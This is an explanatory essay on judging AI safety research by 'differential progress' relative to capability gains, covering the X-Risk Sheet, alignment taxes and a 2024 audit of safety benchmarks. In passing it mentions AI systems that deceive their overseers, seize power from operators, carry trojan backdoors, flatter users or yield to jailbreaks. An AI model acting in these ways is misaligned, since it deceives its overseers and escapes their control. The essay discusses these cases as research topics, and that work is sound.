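# Differential progress as a test of what counts as AI safety research

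## What it means to judge safety research by relative gains

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm through their own errors, people's misuse of them, or the pursuit of goals their makers didn't want. Much of this research also makes the systems better at ordinary tasks, so some analysts of existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects) think that reducing a danger isn't enough for work to count as safety research. They think it must improve safety by more than the accompanying gain in ability would have on its own.

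Car tyres show the difference between absolute and relative gains in safety. A rubber compound with better grip shortens the braking distance, so the car is safer at any given speed. The same grip lets a driver take bends faster, so a carmaker chasing lap times would have wanted the compound anyway. The compound may not improve safety more than the pursuit of speed would have done, if faster cars need grippier tyres in any case. A seat belt, by contrast, adds nothing to the car's speed, so someone seeking only speed would have had no reason to invent it.

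For AI models, the comparison takes two measurements and a baseline. The first measurement is of *general capabilities*, meaning how well a model does many kinds of ordinary tasks, such as reasoning, prediction, coding and planning. The definition is limited to ordinary tasks because no model can do well on every task that a mathematician could define. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which proposed that safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default, accordingly refers to accuracy, decision making and reasoning on typical problems. The second measurement is a safety score, such as the share of attacks that a model withstands. The baseline is the *default trend*, which is how the safety score changes as models become more capable while nobody works specifically on safety. *Differential progress* is the part of a safety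 gain that the default trend does not account for.

If the trend is a straight line, so that each point of general capability brings k points of safety, the arithmetic is short:

differential progress = ΔS − k × ΔC

Here ΔS is the change in the safety score and ΔC the change in general capabilities. When ΔC is positive and comes as a side effect of work aimed at safety, it is a *capabilities externality*. Suppose that k is 2. Four projects, with invented numbers, then compare like this:

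| Project | Capability gain | Safety gain | Safety gain expected by default | Differential progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a larger model | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Train on better human feedback | 3 | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| Let the model look up facts | 4 | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| Add a detector for misuse | 0 | 4 | 0 | +4 |

If we ask only whether safety improved, all four projects pass and the larger model ranks first. If we judge by relative gains, the misuse detector ranks first, the larger model gets no credit, and the fact-finding tool is marked down even though it made the model six points safer. Better feedback also raised capability, but safety improved by more than the trend predicts, so a capability gain does not by itself disqualify a project.

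The reason for subtracting the safety that comes with greater capability is mostly commercial. Companies build more capable models because customers pay for them, so that safety will probably arrive without any help from safety researchers. A researcher who delivers it sooner also brings forward the dangers of the extra capability. Anyone who thinks a particular advance would otherwise have taken many years, or carries little danger, has less reason to subtract.

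The *alignment tax*, a separate quantity, is the performance, money or time given up to make a system safe rather than build the unsafe equivalent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had the idea, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano popularised the term, according to the essay *pop culture alignment research and taxes*. The LessWrong forum's entry *Alignment Tax* describes a range from no tax, where the safe system performs as well as the unsafe one and nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe one, to the maximum, where the system loses all of its performance by being made safe. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates the performance lost, the effort and money spent (on researchers' time, computing and payment for human feedback), and the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned enough to release.

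The tax affects whether companies will adopt a method, since a heavy one would put a firm at a disadvantage in a competitive market. A low tax does not show that the method brought differential progress, however, and the two considerations can conflict. Companies are most willing to adopt methods that also improve the product, including those with a negative tax, where the safer model is also the more useful one. But companies might well have developed such methods without any thought of safety.

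### From technologies to research projects

The idea of judging by relative gains is older than the language models people now apply it to. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a technology with large commercial potential will probably get built, because there are many independent powers, surveillance is limited, and a ban on something that needs neither rare materials nor large factories will leak. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on nanobots that replicate themselves in the wild could end humanity. Bostrom thought people could still influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in which order. He therefore recommended *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards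 posed by other technologies". In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom also considered work that advances attack and defence equally. He called it neutral from a security perspective, but allowed that it might still help against natural hazards or bring benefits unrelated to security. The larger model in the table, with its zero, corresponds to his neutral case, and a zero likewise does not make research worthless or wrong. Convergence Analysis, a research group concerned with existential risk, also distinguishes reducing risk from doing good. Holding back a technology that is very slightly risky but would greatly improve people's lives might count as differential progress and still be a bad idea.

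Ten years after Bostrom, *Intelligence explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) widened the principle from technologies to intellectual progress in general. Muehlhauser and Salamon thought a good outcome from superhuman AI depended partly on solving problems in decision theory and value theory, and a solution to a philosophical problem is not a technology in the usual sense. They recommend, in a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, that progress on AI safety problems outpace progress on AI capability problems, so that safe superhuman AI arrives before any other kind.

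That still compares two bodies of work. Sorting individual projects is a further step, and I think it is harder.

A government can fund a vaccine without funding a weaponised pathogen. But a single machine-learning project often advances safety and capability together, through one change to one model, so nobody can choose to advance safety first. The only available test for such a project is how much it advances each, compared with what would have happened without it.

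People disagree even about which whole technologies are defensive. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield. It looks defensive, yet many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Some knowledgeable people have told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. The most awkward example is from Bostrom's own 2002 paper, which lists superintelligence among the technologies to speed up because it would help against other dangers, including nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would classify it that way now, and wonders how far the classification just reflects whichever danger people are worried about at the time.

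### Why capability can help or harm

Superintelligence could make AI safer or more dangerous because greater ability reduces some risks and increases others. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) notes that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents but could cause more harm in malicious hands. For example, a model that knows more chemistry is less likely to tell a householder that two cleaning products are safe to mix when they aren't, but a poisoner can use the same knowledge. A system with the wrong goal also does more damage the better it plans, and it may be better at deceiving the people who check on it. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow an old distinction from moral philosophy, in which an agent can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind.

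In the arithmetic above, k differs from one safety measure to the next and is negative for some. Suppose a score for resistance to misuse falls by two points with every point of capability. A developer adds three points of capability and, through careful work, limits the loss to one point where the trend predicted six. That is five points of differential progress, but the new model is easier to misuse than the old one. If the three points of capability were coming anyway, this is a success, because the developer has prevented most of the damage. If the developer could have left them out, the world is slightly worse off and the positive number is misleading.

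### Why definitions do not settle it

Relative gains have to be measured because it is hard to define safety and capability so that they don't overlap. One example is *alignment*, the part of safety research concerned with getting systems to pursue the right things. Suppose an aligned system is one that does what its user intends. A chess program's user intends it to win, so a programmer who helps it win more often by making it look further ahead has done alignment research. By the same definition, so has a developer who uses more computing power to train a language model, because its answers come closer to what users wanted.

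The usual fix is to define alignment by what the system is trying to do, regardless of whether it succeeds. Researchers call this *intent alignment*. An assistant who tries to book the right train and misreads the timetable is loyal but not very competent, and teaching them to read timetables would not make them more loyal. By this definition, the stronger chess program is no better aligned than the weaker one, because both are trying to win.

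This works well for chess, where everyone agrees on what winning is, but less well where a system has to learn the goal. A program might infer a person's goals from their choices, wrongly assume that people never choose by mistake, and so arrive at the wrong goals. The program is trying to serve the person as it models them, and the definition doesn't settle whether it has failed at alignment or at competence. An observer who sees only behaviour may be unable to tell a system that is wrong about what its user wants from one that is pursuing something else. Some critics make the more practical objection that the narrow definition treats urgent problems, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by AI systems, as matters of competence, which makes them look less important than they are.

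One can also define capability as anything that makes a system more useful to a person or a company. All alignment research then counts as capabilities research, so the definition does not separate the two. Alignment would still be only a small part of capabilities research, since faster chips and better programming libraries make AI more powerful without addressing what a system should be trying to do. Companies may also have no commercial reason to solve some alignment problems. For example, a company could make money from a very competent agent with no compassion as long as it kept that agent under control.

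Ren and colleagues collect the intuitive arguments on both sides and label them all dubious. People who want to keep alignment separate from capability say that capability is what a system can do, while "aimability" is how readily people can direct it towards a goal. Others reply that satisfying human preferences is so broad a goal that it amounts to building general intelligence, since humans prefer smarter models. Both arguments are plausible, so they don't settle the question. Ren and colleagues observe that performance and security are easier to tell apart in ordinary computing. If they were as entangled as ability and safety are in AI, a manufacturer could pass off building a faster machine as security research. They propose relying on measurement instead of verbal distinctions.

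Some researchers use a rule of thumb that doesn't require a definition of alignment. They avoid any problem that somebody will almost certainly solve by default, either because many people are already working on it successfully or because nobody can build a powerful system without solving it first. Here the default trend is a forecast of what other people will solve. Two researchers who cannot agree on what "alignment" means may still be able to say what each expects the industry to fix on its own, which gives them something more useful to disagree about.

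### What hangs on the label

Funding is the most obvious thing at stake. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues suggest in *Differential technology development* that the principle could inform government research funding, regulation and philanthropic spending on research. Nielsen writes that funders increasingly base decisions on the category, and he worries that they could end up creating more problems than they solve. He has particular reason to worry because he is among those who argue that some alignment and safety work has plausibly hastened superintelligence. If he is right, a funder who pays for such work as safety research adds to the danger as well as helping to reduce it.

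The same difficulty arises when a laboratory wants to share its safety results freely but keep its capability results private, because it has to decide which results are which. If a method advances both, publishing it gives the capability gain to competitors, while keeping it secret denies other developers a way to make their models safer.

Reputations also depend on whether work is labeled safety research. Ren and colleagues use the word *safetywashing* for presenting techniques as safety research when they improve safety no more than they improve a system's other properties. If a company trains a larger model and announces progress on safety because its safety scores rose, it is right about the scores, but it may have done only what a competitor with no interest in safety would also have done.

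The label also determines how much safety work there appears to be. People who argue that the next researcher or dollar should go to safety because it is neglected need to know how many researchers and dollars it already has. If the count includes every project that makes a commercial assistant follow instructions better, safety looks like a well-funded field backed by the largest companies. The field is smaller if only projects that beat the default trend count, but nobody can say how much smaller without measuring that trend.

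## The 2022 proposal to improve safety faster than capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika suggested that safety researchers take the measurements themselves and publish them with their results. They explained why with a diagram of three models. A researcher starts with Model A and wants to raise its score on some test of safety. Model B scores higher than A on safety and the same on general capabilities. Model C scores higher than A on both. If the researcher reports only the safety score, readers can't tell whether the new model is like B or C.

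Hendrycks and Mazeika think B is the clearer improvement. They don't call C harmful, since they expect humanity to need greater capabilities eventually. But C's extra capability could lower or raise the total risk, and the safety score doesn't show which.

Plenty of ordinary machine-learning work produces models like C. Pretraining a model on a large general dataset before it learns a particular task makes it more accurate and improves some measures of robustness. An agent that plans further ahead can achieve harder goals, and it may also take fewer irreversible actions. Researchers who start from a safety goal, such as satisfying users' preferences, can also produce a model like C.

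### Two measurements and a trend line

Under the proposal, researchers first measure how much their method improves a chosen safety score. They then measure its effect on a metric that usually rises with general capability, such as a game-playing agent's score on Atari games or an image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. More cautious researchers can also report whether the method leaves this capability metric roughly unchanged.

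Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs unlike anything in a model's training data. For example, a classifier trained to recognise dogs and kettles should flag an image of a microbe. Detectors are usually scored by the chance that, given one anomalous image and one ordinary image, they rate the anomalous one as more unusual. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

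They plot this score against ImageNet accuracy for a range of models. More accurate models tend to detect anomalies better, although nobody built them for that purpose, so ordinary models form a rising line. A method that only improves accuracy moves a model along the line. A method aimed at anomaly detection can move a model above the line without making it much more accurate, and the model's height above the line is the differential progress.

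The default trend line comes from many models other than the researcher's own, however, and the two recommended measurements don't provide it. A researcher whose method adds four points of safety and three of accuracy can't tell from those numbers whether the method beat the default trend. The line is easy to draw for ImageNet, which has many public classifiers to test, but harder for a new safety measure tried on only one model. Ren and colleagues later drew such lines for language models. Researchers can skip this step only if their method leaves capability unchanged, since the default trend then predicts no gain in safety.

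The line also depends on how the models became accurate. Hendrycks co-wrote a companion series of forum posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety*, and its fifth post (2022) estimates how much capability and safety help each other in each of a dozen or so research areas. According to the post, greater accuracy somewhat helps anomaly detection, but mixup, a common way of improving classifiers by training them on blends of two images, harms it. So two classifiers can be equally accurate but differ in safety before anyone has worked on safety, and forecasting the default trend partly means forecasting which training methods companies will adopt next.

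Hendrycks and his co-author add that if the trend continued, even a perfectly accurate classifier would be far from perfect at detecting anomalies. That is a good reason to work on anomaly detection directly, whatever one thinks about the dangers of capability.

Anomaly detection is an unusually easy case for the proposal. Most researchers in the area take a finished model and look for a better way to compute an anomaly score from it. They don't alter the model, so its accuracy can't change. Most other kinds of safety research involve changing the model.

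### Separating the parts of a safety goal

Some safety goals include a capability goal that researchers can separate out. The main example in Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper is truthfulness, which they divide into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model has correct beliefs. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. An honest model reports what it believes, so a model that says Sydney is the capital of Australia because it believes this is honest but inaccurate. Training for accuracy advances general capabilities, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead.

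To follow this advice, researchers need scores that don't mix the parts again. A common score for probabilistic predictions, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the probability that a model gave its answer and what happened, counting 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. Take two imaginary models:

- One gets 60% of questions right and always claims to be 60% sure. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.24.
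- The other gets 90% right and always claims to be 80% sure. Its stated confidence is ten points too low, and its Brier score is 0.10.

The worse-calibrated model gets the better Brier score because it is more accurate. A team using this score could therefore report progress on calibration when it had only trained a more accurate model. The *Pragmatic AI Safety* post recommends measures such as expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In this example, the error is 0 for the less accurate model and 10 percentage points for the other. Many calibration methods also adjust a finished model's stated probabilities without changing its answers, so they avoid capabilities externalities in the same way as the anomaly detectors.

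Honesty is harder to improve without also improving capabilities. Hendrycks and his co-author chose it over truthfulness to avoid capabilities externalities, but they note that a good lie detector might uncover knowledge that a model has but doesn't use, which developers could then use to make the model more useful. They suggest studying how a model represents truth in general instead of querying what it knows. But they see little evidence that models become more honest by default as they become more capable, and a more capable model may get away with more lies. If they're right, commercial progress won't make models honest, and almost any gain in honesty is differential progress.

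They treat human preferences in a similar way. People's judgements about which of two summaries is better contain a lot of information about how to write summaries, so a model that learns them gets better at writing. Judgements about wellbeing, fairness or promises contain much less information about ordinary tasks, but work on them can still increase capability. For example, some moral theories judge an act by its consequences, and one way to apply them is to build a model that predicts consequences better, which would be a large gain in capability. Hendrycks and his co-author recommend that researchers use only the predictive ability that models already have.

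A calibrated, honest model can still be easier to sell. A hospital might choose a diagnostic system that reports its uncertainty over an equally accurate one that doesn't. Hendrycks and Mazeika wouldn't count this commercial advantage as a capabilities externality, because they define general capabilities by what a model can do, not by how well it sells.

### The questions on the X-Risk Sheet

For work that is hard to reduce to two scores, the paper includes the X-Risk Sheet, a form of fifteen questions that researchers can fill in and attach to their papers. Question 8, the last in a group on long-term impact, is about whether developers would adopt the method under commercial pressure. Questions 9 to 14 are about the balance between safety and capabilities. The sheet has no total score, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive.

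They filled in sheets for five existing papers, including one on a well-known method of adversarial training by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels very slightly. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change that would most increase the network's error, and the network learns to give the right label anyway. In the table below, a tick counts against the method.

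| Question | What the researcher reports | Answer for adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Competitive pressures | Whether the approach trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic usefulness | Ticked |
| 9. Overview | How the work improves safety more than general capabilities | It reduces accuracy on ordinary images and raises training costs, while fixing a security weakness |
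| 10. Red teaming | How the work could hasten general capabilities or existential risks | Other adversarial training research has improved language models |
| 11. General tasks | Whether it advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on | Not ticked |
| 12. General goals | Whether it helps with prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, following clear instructions and similar aims | Not ticked |
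| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | Whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in people | Not ticked |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Whether safety improves along with, or because of, other capabilities | Not ticked |

Question 13 is based on the idea that if well-educated people are much better at a skill, a model that improves at it is probably improving in general. Question 10 requires researchers to argue against their own work. For the paper under review, the answer is that others have used adversarial training to make language models better overall. Hendrycks and Mazeika still left questions 11 and 12 unticked, because they regarded that improvement as a one-off and the paper didn't include it.

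The answers depend on judgement as much as measurement. Another sheet covers a paper of their own, which introduced a set of text adventure games for testing whether agents behave morally. To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the team made a widely used software library generate text more efficiently. Question 12 lists efficiency, and they admit the change contributed to capabilities research, but they didn't tick the box because other tools already gave similar speed. That's a sensible argument about what would have happened anyway, but any team can argue this way about its own side effects without anyone checking.

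All five sheets are for papers that Hendrycks and Mazeika chose as examples of reducing risk. None of the sheets is for a project that fails, so a reader doesn't learn how many ticks would be too many.

### When cost and benefit both count against a method

A method that makes a model much less capable, such as adversarial training for images, gets a tick on question 8, because competing companies won't use it unless regulators make them. A method that makes a model safer by making it more capable, as pretraining does, gets a tick on question 14, because it has a capabilities externality. To avoid both ticks, a method has to leave capability roughly unchanged or reduce it slightly, since question 8 is only about strong trade-offs, while question 14 has no such threshold.

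Question 8 concerns adoption and question 14 concerns side effects, so they don't contradict each other. But a method with a negative alignment tax does best on question 8 but gets a tick on question 14, and the sheet has no rule for weighing the two.

The same family of techniques can reduce a model's performance in one domain and improve it in another. According to the *Pragmatic AI Safety* post, adversarial training drastically reduces the accuracy of image classifiers, whereas training language models on hand-written misleading examples seems to improve their general capabilities. Someone deciding whether "adversarial robustness" counts as safety research would have to give different answers for images and text.

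The balance test gives no credit to research that reduces the accuracy lost to a safety method. Imagine a robust classifier that labels 60% of ordinary photographs correctly, and a new training method that raises this to 70% without changing its resistance to attack. Capability rises by ten points and safety by none, so the subtraction in the previous section gives differential progress of −10k. This is close to zero, because general capabilities barely help adversarial robustness and so k is close to zero. Elsewhere in their paper, though, Hendrycks and Mazeika urge researchers to do this kind of work, because future developers will weigh each safety feature's drawbacks against its benefits. They note that most real uses of image classification go without adversarial training because of its drawbacks. I'd count the new training method as a real advance in safety, because a technique only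 reduces risk in the systems whose developers use it.

The opposite case is power-aversion, a model's tendency to avoid gaining more power than a task requires. It has no capabilities externality by default, since it restricts what the model can do. But Hendrycks and Mazeika compare such a model to an employee without ambition, whom a company may not want, and the post includes the objection that no military would want this without international coordination. They reply that a system that takes power from its operators would destroy economic value in the long run. That is true, but it may not persuade a company worried about its competitors this year.

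### Four readings of the criterion

"Improve safety faster than capability" can mean several things, and the paper's wording supports more than one of them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reject counting any *absolute gain* in the safety score, because capability may have risen as well. They recommend improving the balance between safety and capabilities, which they loosely call a *ratio*. They also write that safety research should improve safety *more than it would have improved by default*. For extra caution, they suggest that safety researchers cause *no externality* at all, which would rule out anything that raises general capabilities.

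The proposal's reason for avoiding externalities is the default trend. But that reason doesn't justify such a strict rule, because a project can raise capability and still beat the trend, as the better human feedback did in the previous section's table.

The readings can disagree about the same projects. Suppose model A scores 60 on both safety and capability, and the default trend is half a point of safety per point of capability. Method B adds 8 points of safety and no capability, C adds 10 points of safety and 20 of capability, and D adds 12 points of safety and 10 of capability.

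| Model | Safety | Capability | Absolute gain | Ratio | Gain beyond trend | Externality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | – | 1.00 | – | – |
| B | 68 | 60 | 8 | 1.13 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 10 | 0.88 | 0 | 20 |
| D | 72 | 70 | 12 | 1.03 | 7 | 10 |

By absolute gain, D ranks first, followed by C and then B. By ratio, the order is B, D, C, and C is worse than the model it started from. Gain beyond the trend gives the same order as the ratio, but C is neither better nor worse than expected. Only B passes a rule that allows no externality.

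The ratio has a serious defect, which is that it depends on where the capability scale starts. Suppose the capability score is the number of questions a model answers correctly, and the examiners add 80 questions so easy that all four models get every one right. Each capability score goes up by 80:

| Model | Safety | New capability score | New ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 140 | 0.429 |
| B | 68 | 140 | 0.486 |
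| C | 70 | 160 | 0.438 |
| D | 72 | 150 | 0.480 |

C was worse than A and is now better, although none of the models has changed. A ratio rises whenever a method's safety gain per point of capability is greater than the ratio it started from. C gains half a point of safety per point of capability, which lowers the ratio when A's is 1 but raises it when A's is 0.429. Adding more than 60 easy questions reverses the verdict. In effect, the ratio compares each method with a trend that depends on where the examiners set zero, when it should depend on evidence about models.

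The extra questions don't change the gain beyond the trend, because it uses only differences between scores. But the gain depends heavily on the estimated slope. If the true slope were 0.3 instead of 0.5, D would beat B by 9 points to 8, and C would have 4 points of differential progress instead of none. B and D tie at a slope of 0.4, so a researcher would need a fairly precise estimate to rank them, and a handful of models may not provide one.

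The unit of safety also matters. Hendrycks and Mazeika like to count reliability in "nines", so that going from 90% to 99% counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. This measures the proportion of failures that a method removes. If the safety scores above are percentages of attacks withstood, B reduces failures from 40% to 32%, a cut of one fifth. At D's level of capability, the trend predicts 35% and D has 28%, which is also one fifth lower, so B and D are equal when counted in nines. C is on the trend line in either unit and gets no credit.

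Of the four definitions, I think the gain beyond the trend best captures what the proposal is after, and the ratio should be dropped. The rule against externalities is cruder but more practical, because a researcher whose method leaves capability unchanged needs only the two recommended measurements and not the slope of the trend. The *Pragmatic AI Safety* post recommends the rule for research areas "at scale", and it's easier to ask thousands of researchers to leave capability alone than to have each of them estimate a trend.

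The rule's drawback is that it excludes D, the safest model in the table. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has objected that giving up such work delays AI progress only slightly. The rule also relies on a broad enough capability test, since a method that leaves ImageNet accuracy unchanged might still improve something that ImageNet doesn't measure.

### Replies to objections

Hendrycks and Mazeika answer three objections to keeping safety researchers away from capabilities work.

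One objection to the 2022 proposal is that researchers need more capable models to study their dangers. The proposers reply that there are already plenty of important, neglected and tractable safety problems, that capabilities research is not short of people, and that safety researchers can use more capable models once others have built them. In their own rough ratings, seven of twelve safety problems get the highest mark for neglect. According to the companion post, a handful of people were working on power-aversion in 2022 and nobody was working on systems that do moral philosophy.

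More recent lists of problems mostly support the 2022 proposal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which came out of an international meeting in May 2026, updated the previous year's list partly because developers had deployed more autonomous agents, and more capable ones. More capable systems gave safety researchers new problems to study, but the researchers didn't have to build those systems themselves.

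A version of the objection still applies, however. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked members of its alignment team to describe open problems because researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks often struggle to find work they can do today that will still be useful for future systems. AI will have transformed the world by the time those systems exist, so it is hard to know which of today's results will carry over. In some areas, weak models also hold the research back. The post rates power-aversion as less tractable because studying it relies on agents that make sequences of decisions, and such agents were not well developed at the time.

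Waiting for others to build the models also works only if safety researchers can get access to them. The post notes that academics rarely study the adversarial robustness of large systems because they lack the computing power. I think the reply shows that safety researchers needn't advance capabilities themselves, but not that they can do good work without access to the best models. A researcher might reasonably join a leading laboratory to get that access.

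Hendrycks and Mazeika question the argument that well-meaning developers should stay ahead of the others. They doubt that anyone can reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if someone could, they say, the lead would not necessarily reduce risk more than spending the same resources on safety research.

"Not necessarily" is a weak claim. A developer with a long lead could accept a higher alignment tax, because it could slow down for safety without falling behind. Such a lead might be worth more than some extra safety research, particularly if the closest rival is reckless. The criterion misses this because it measures how much safety and capability a project adds, not who ends up with them.

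The best reason to be suspicious of the argument for racing is that every developer can make it about itself. If five companies each believe they have the purest motives, all five will race. An argument for racing therefore needs to include conditions under which a company should stop. *Principles for the AGI Race* suggests some, using the American project to build an atomic bomb before Hitler did. Someone who joined for that reason should have been sure there was no better way, and should have wanted to stop as soon as Hitler was no longer likely to get a bomb. It also predicts that AI companies will make a series of risky decisions as their systems improve, each time gambling on whether the system has become dangerous. A company that is ahead still has to gamble, and good motives don't improve its odds very much.

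One objection is that safety work makes people trust systems they shouldn't, which would lead companies to deploy dangerous systems sooner. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many companies clearly had no credible safety effort, that some didn't even have a safety research team, and that the field should watch for false confidence in future.

This reply is mostly about the state of the industry in 2022, and it becomes weaker as companies build up safety teams. It also assumes that the problem is a false impression of safety. *When is AI safety research harmful*, an essay on the same worry, describes a case where the impression is correct at first. Without any safety research, a household robot would injure children while cleaning, and nobody would buy it. With some safety research, weak robots are safe, so companies make money from them and build stronger ones. If abilities then improve in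 sudden jumps, a stronger system may look as safe as the weak ones did until it fails badly, even though nobody has faked a test or exaggerated a result.

One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's own sheets assesses a method for detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours in a model that a secret input triggers. They acknowledge that reliable detection could lead armed forces to trust AI more and put it into weapons. They judge the method worthwhile anyway, because armed forces have strong incentives to build such weapons regardless, and because detecting trojans makes it harder for an enemy to take control of a system.

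That seems right for trojans, but they reached the conclusion by guessing how armies would behave, and neither of their two measurements would have helped. Method B in the worked example has the same problem. It passes every version of the test because it adds eight points of safety and nothing to capability. But if a company was waiting for those eight points before releasing its product, B will still bring the release forward.

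## The 2024 audit of safety benchmarks

In 2024 Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, collected the scores needed to estimate default trends for language models. They took well-known safety *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring a model's responses, and checked whether more capable models scored higher on each one. Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability, so a company could raise them just by training a larger model.

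### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, which developers have trained to hold conversations and follow instructions, and separately tested 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text. All were open models, ranging from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to Falcon, with 180 billion.

The team ran every model on twelve ordinary tests, including MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school maths problems. They put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, then rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that tests with widely spread scores wouldn't count for more than the others.

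Each model is then a point in a space with twelve dimensions. The *first principal component* is the direction in which these points are most spread out. It gives each test a weight w, and a model's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results z:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

This one direction accounts for 70.8% of the variation in the table for chat models and 78.3% for base models. If the twelve tests measured unrelated skills, each direction would account for only about 8%. The weights on the tests probably matter little. adamk, one of the team, expected a plain average of the tests to give very similar results, in a comment on the LessWrong summary of the audit, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024).

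The team then scored the same models on each safety benchmark so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For attacks, the score was the share that failed. They ranked the models by capability and by safety and computed the *Spearman correlation* between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the orders are identical, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

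The capability score comes from tests, so it could reflect quirks that tests share. As a check, the team also ranked the models by training computation, which they could obtain or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models. Among base models, the two rankings had a correlation of 96.5%.

The audit classed a safety benchmark's correlation with general capability as low if it was below 40%. For comparison, it cited a correlation of 81.5% between maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Its own capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Neither figure implies a cut-off at 40%. A more useful comparison is with MATH, one of the twelve capability tests, which had a correlation of only 61.5% with the capability score it helped to produce. Some safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with that score than MATH did.

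### The results, with their signs

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Chat models: capability | Chat models: training computation | Base models: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, according to a language model acting as judge | +78.7% | +79.8% | +64.2% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral judgements | +82.2% | +81.6% | +70.3% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | +81.2% | +83.1% | +69.7% |
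| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | +77.7% | +77.2% | +80.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% | −65.6% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Resisting prompts designed to get round a model's refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% | −79.2% |
| Jailbreaks found by an attacking model | The same, against automated attacks | −42.8% | −22.5% | −78.7% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% | −92.5% |

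Companies can expect the scores in the first four rows to rise as models improve. The safety score in the last row falls instead, because a more capable model knows more biology, including the dangerous parts. The chemical and cybersecurity parts of WMDP gave similar results.

A cut-off of 40% doesn't suit negative correlations well. Ren and colleagues call the correlation low for both sycophancy (−66.8%) and MACHIAVELLI (−49.9%), a set of text adventures that tests whether agents behave harmfully. These correlations are low in the sense that a company can't raise its scores by training a larger model, but they suggest that a larger model will tend to score worse. In the arithmetic of differential progress, k is negative, so a developer who keeps sycophancy constant while capability rises has done better than the default trend.

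The scoring rule can affect a benchmark's correlation with capability as much as the subject does. TruthfulQA also has a version in which models write their own answers. Among chat models, the correlation was 32.8%, below the cut-off, when the score counted only truth, and 72.9% when answers also had to be informative. Even a weak model can avoid saying anything false by declining to comment.

Tests of robustness are similarly split. In vision, researchers use "adversarial robustness" to describe both accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often mislabel, and resistance to pixel changes computed to fool the classifier. Accuracy on ImageNet-A had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary ImageNet accuracy, while resistance to pixel changes had a correlation of −41.8%.

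### Calibration measured in two ways

Ren and colleagues tested the 2022 advice about calibration by measuring the calibration of the same models with two scores. For chat models answering MMLU questions, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Root-mean-square calibration error, which measures the typical gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, had only a 20.1% correlation. For image classifiers, the figures were 98.5% and 15.2%, respectively.

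The reason is that the Brier score adds two quantities together. For the confidence c that a model gives its chosen answer, with a(c) the share of answers that are right at that confidence,

Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c) × (1 − a(c))

The first term is calibration error, and the second, called refinement, depends only on how often the answers are right. For the two imaginary models in the previous section, the terms come out like this:

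| | Calibration error term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% right, claims 60% | (0.6 − 0.6)² = 0 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% right, claims 80% | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.10 |

Squaring makes the calibration term small. The second model would still have the better Brier score if it claimed to be only 52% sure, a serious calibration error. The refinement term therefore largely decides the ranking of models that differ widely in accuracy. Root-mean-square calibration error is the square root of the calibration term alone, so accuracy has no direct effect on it.

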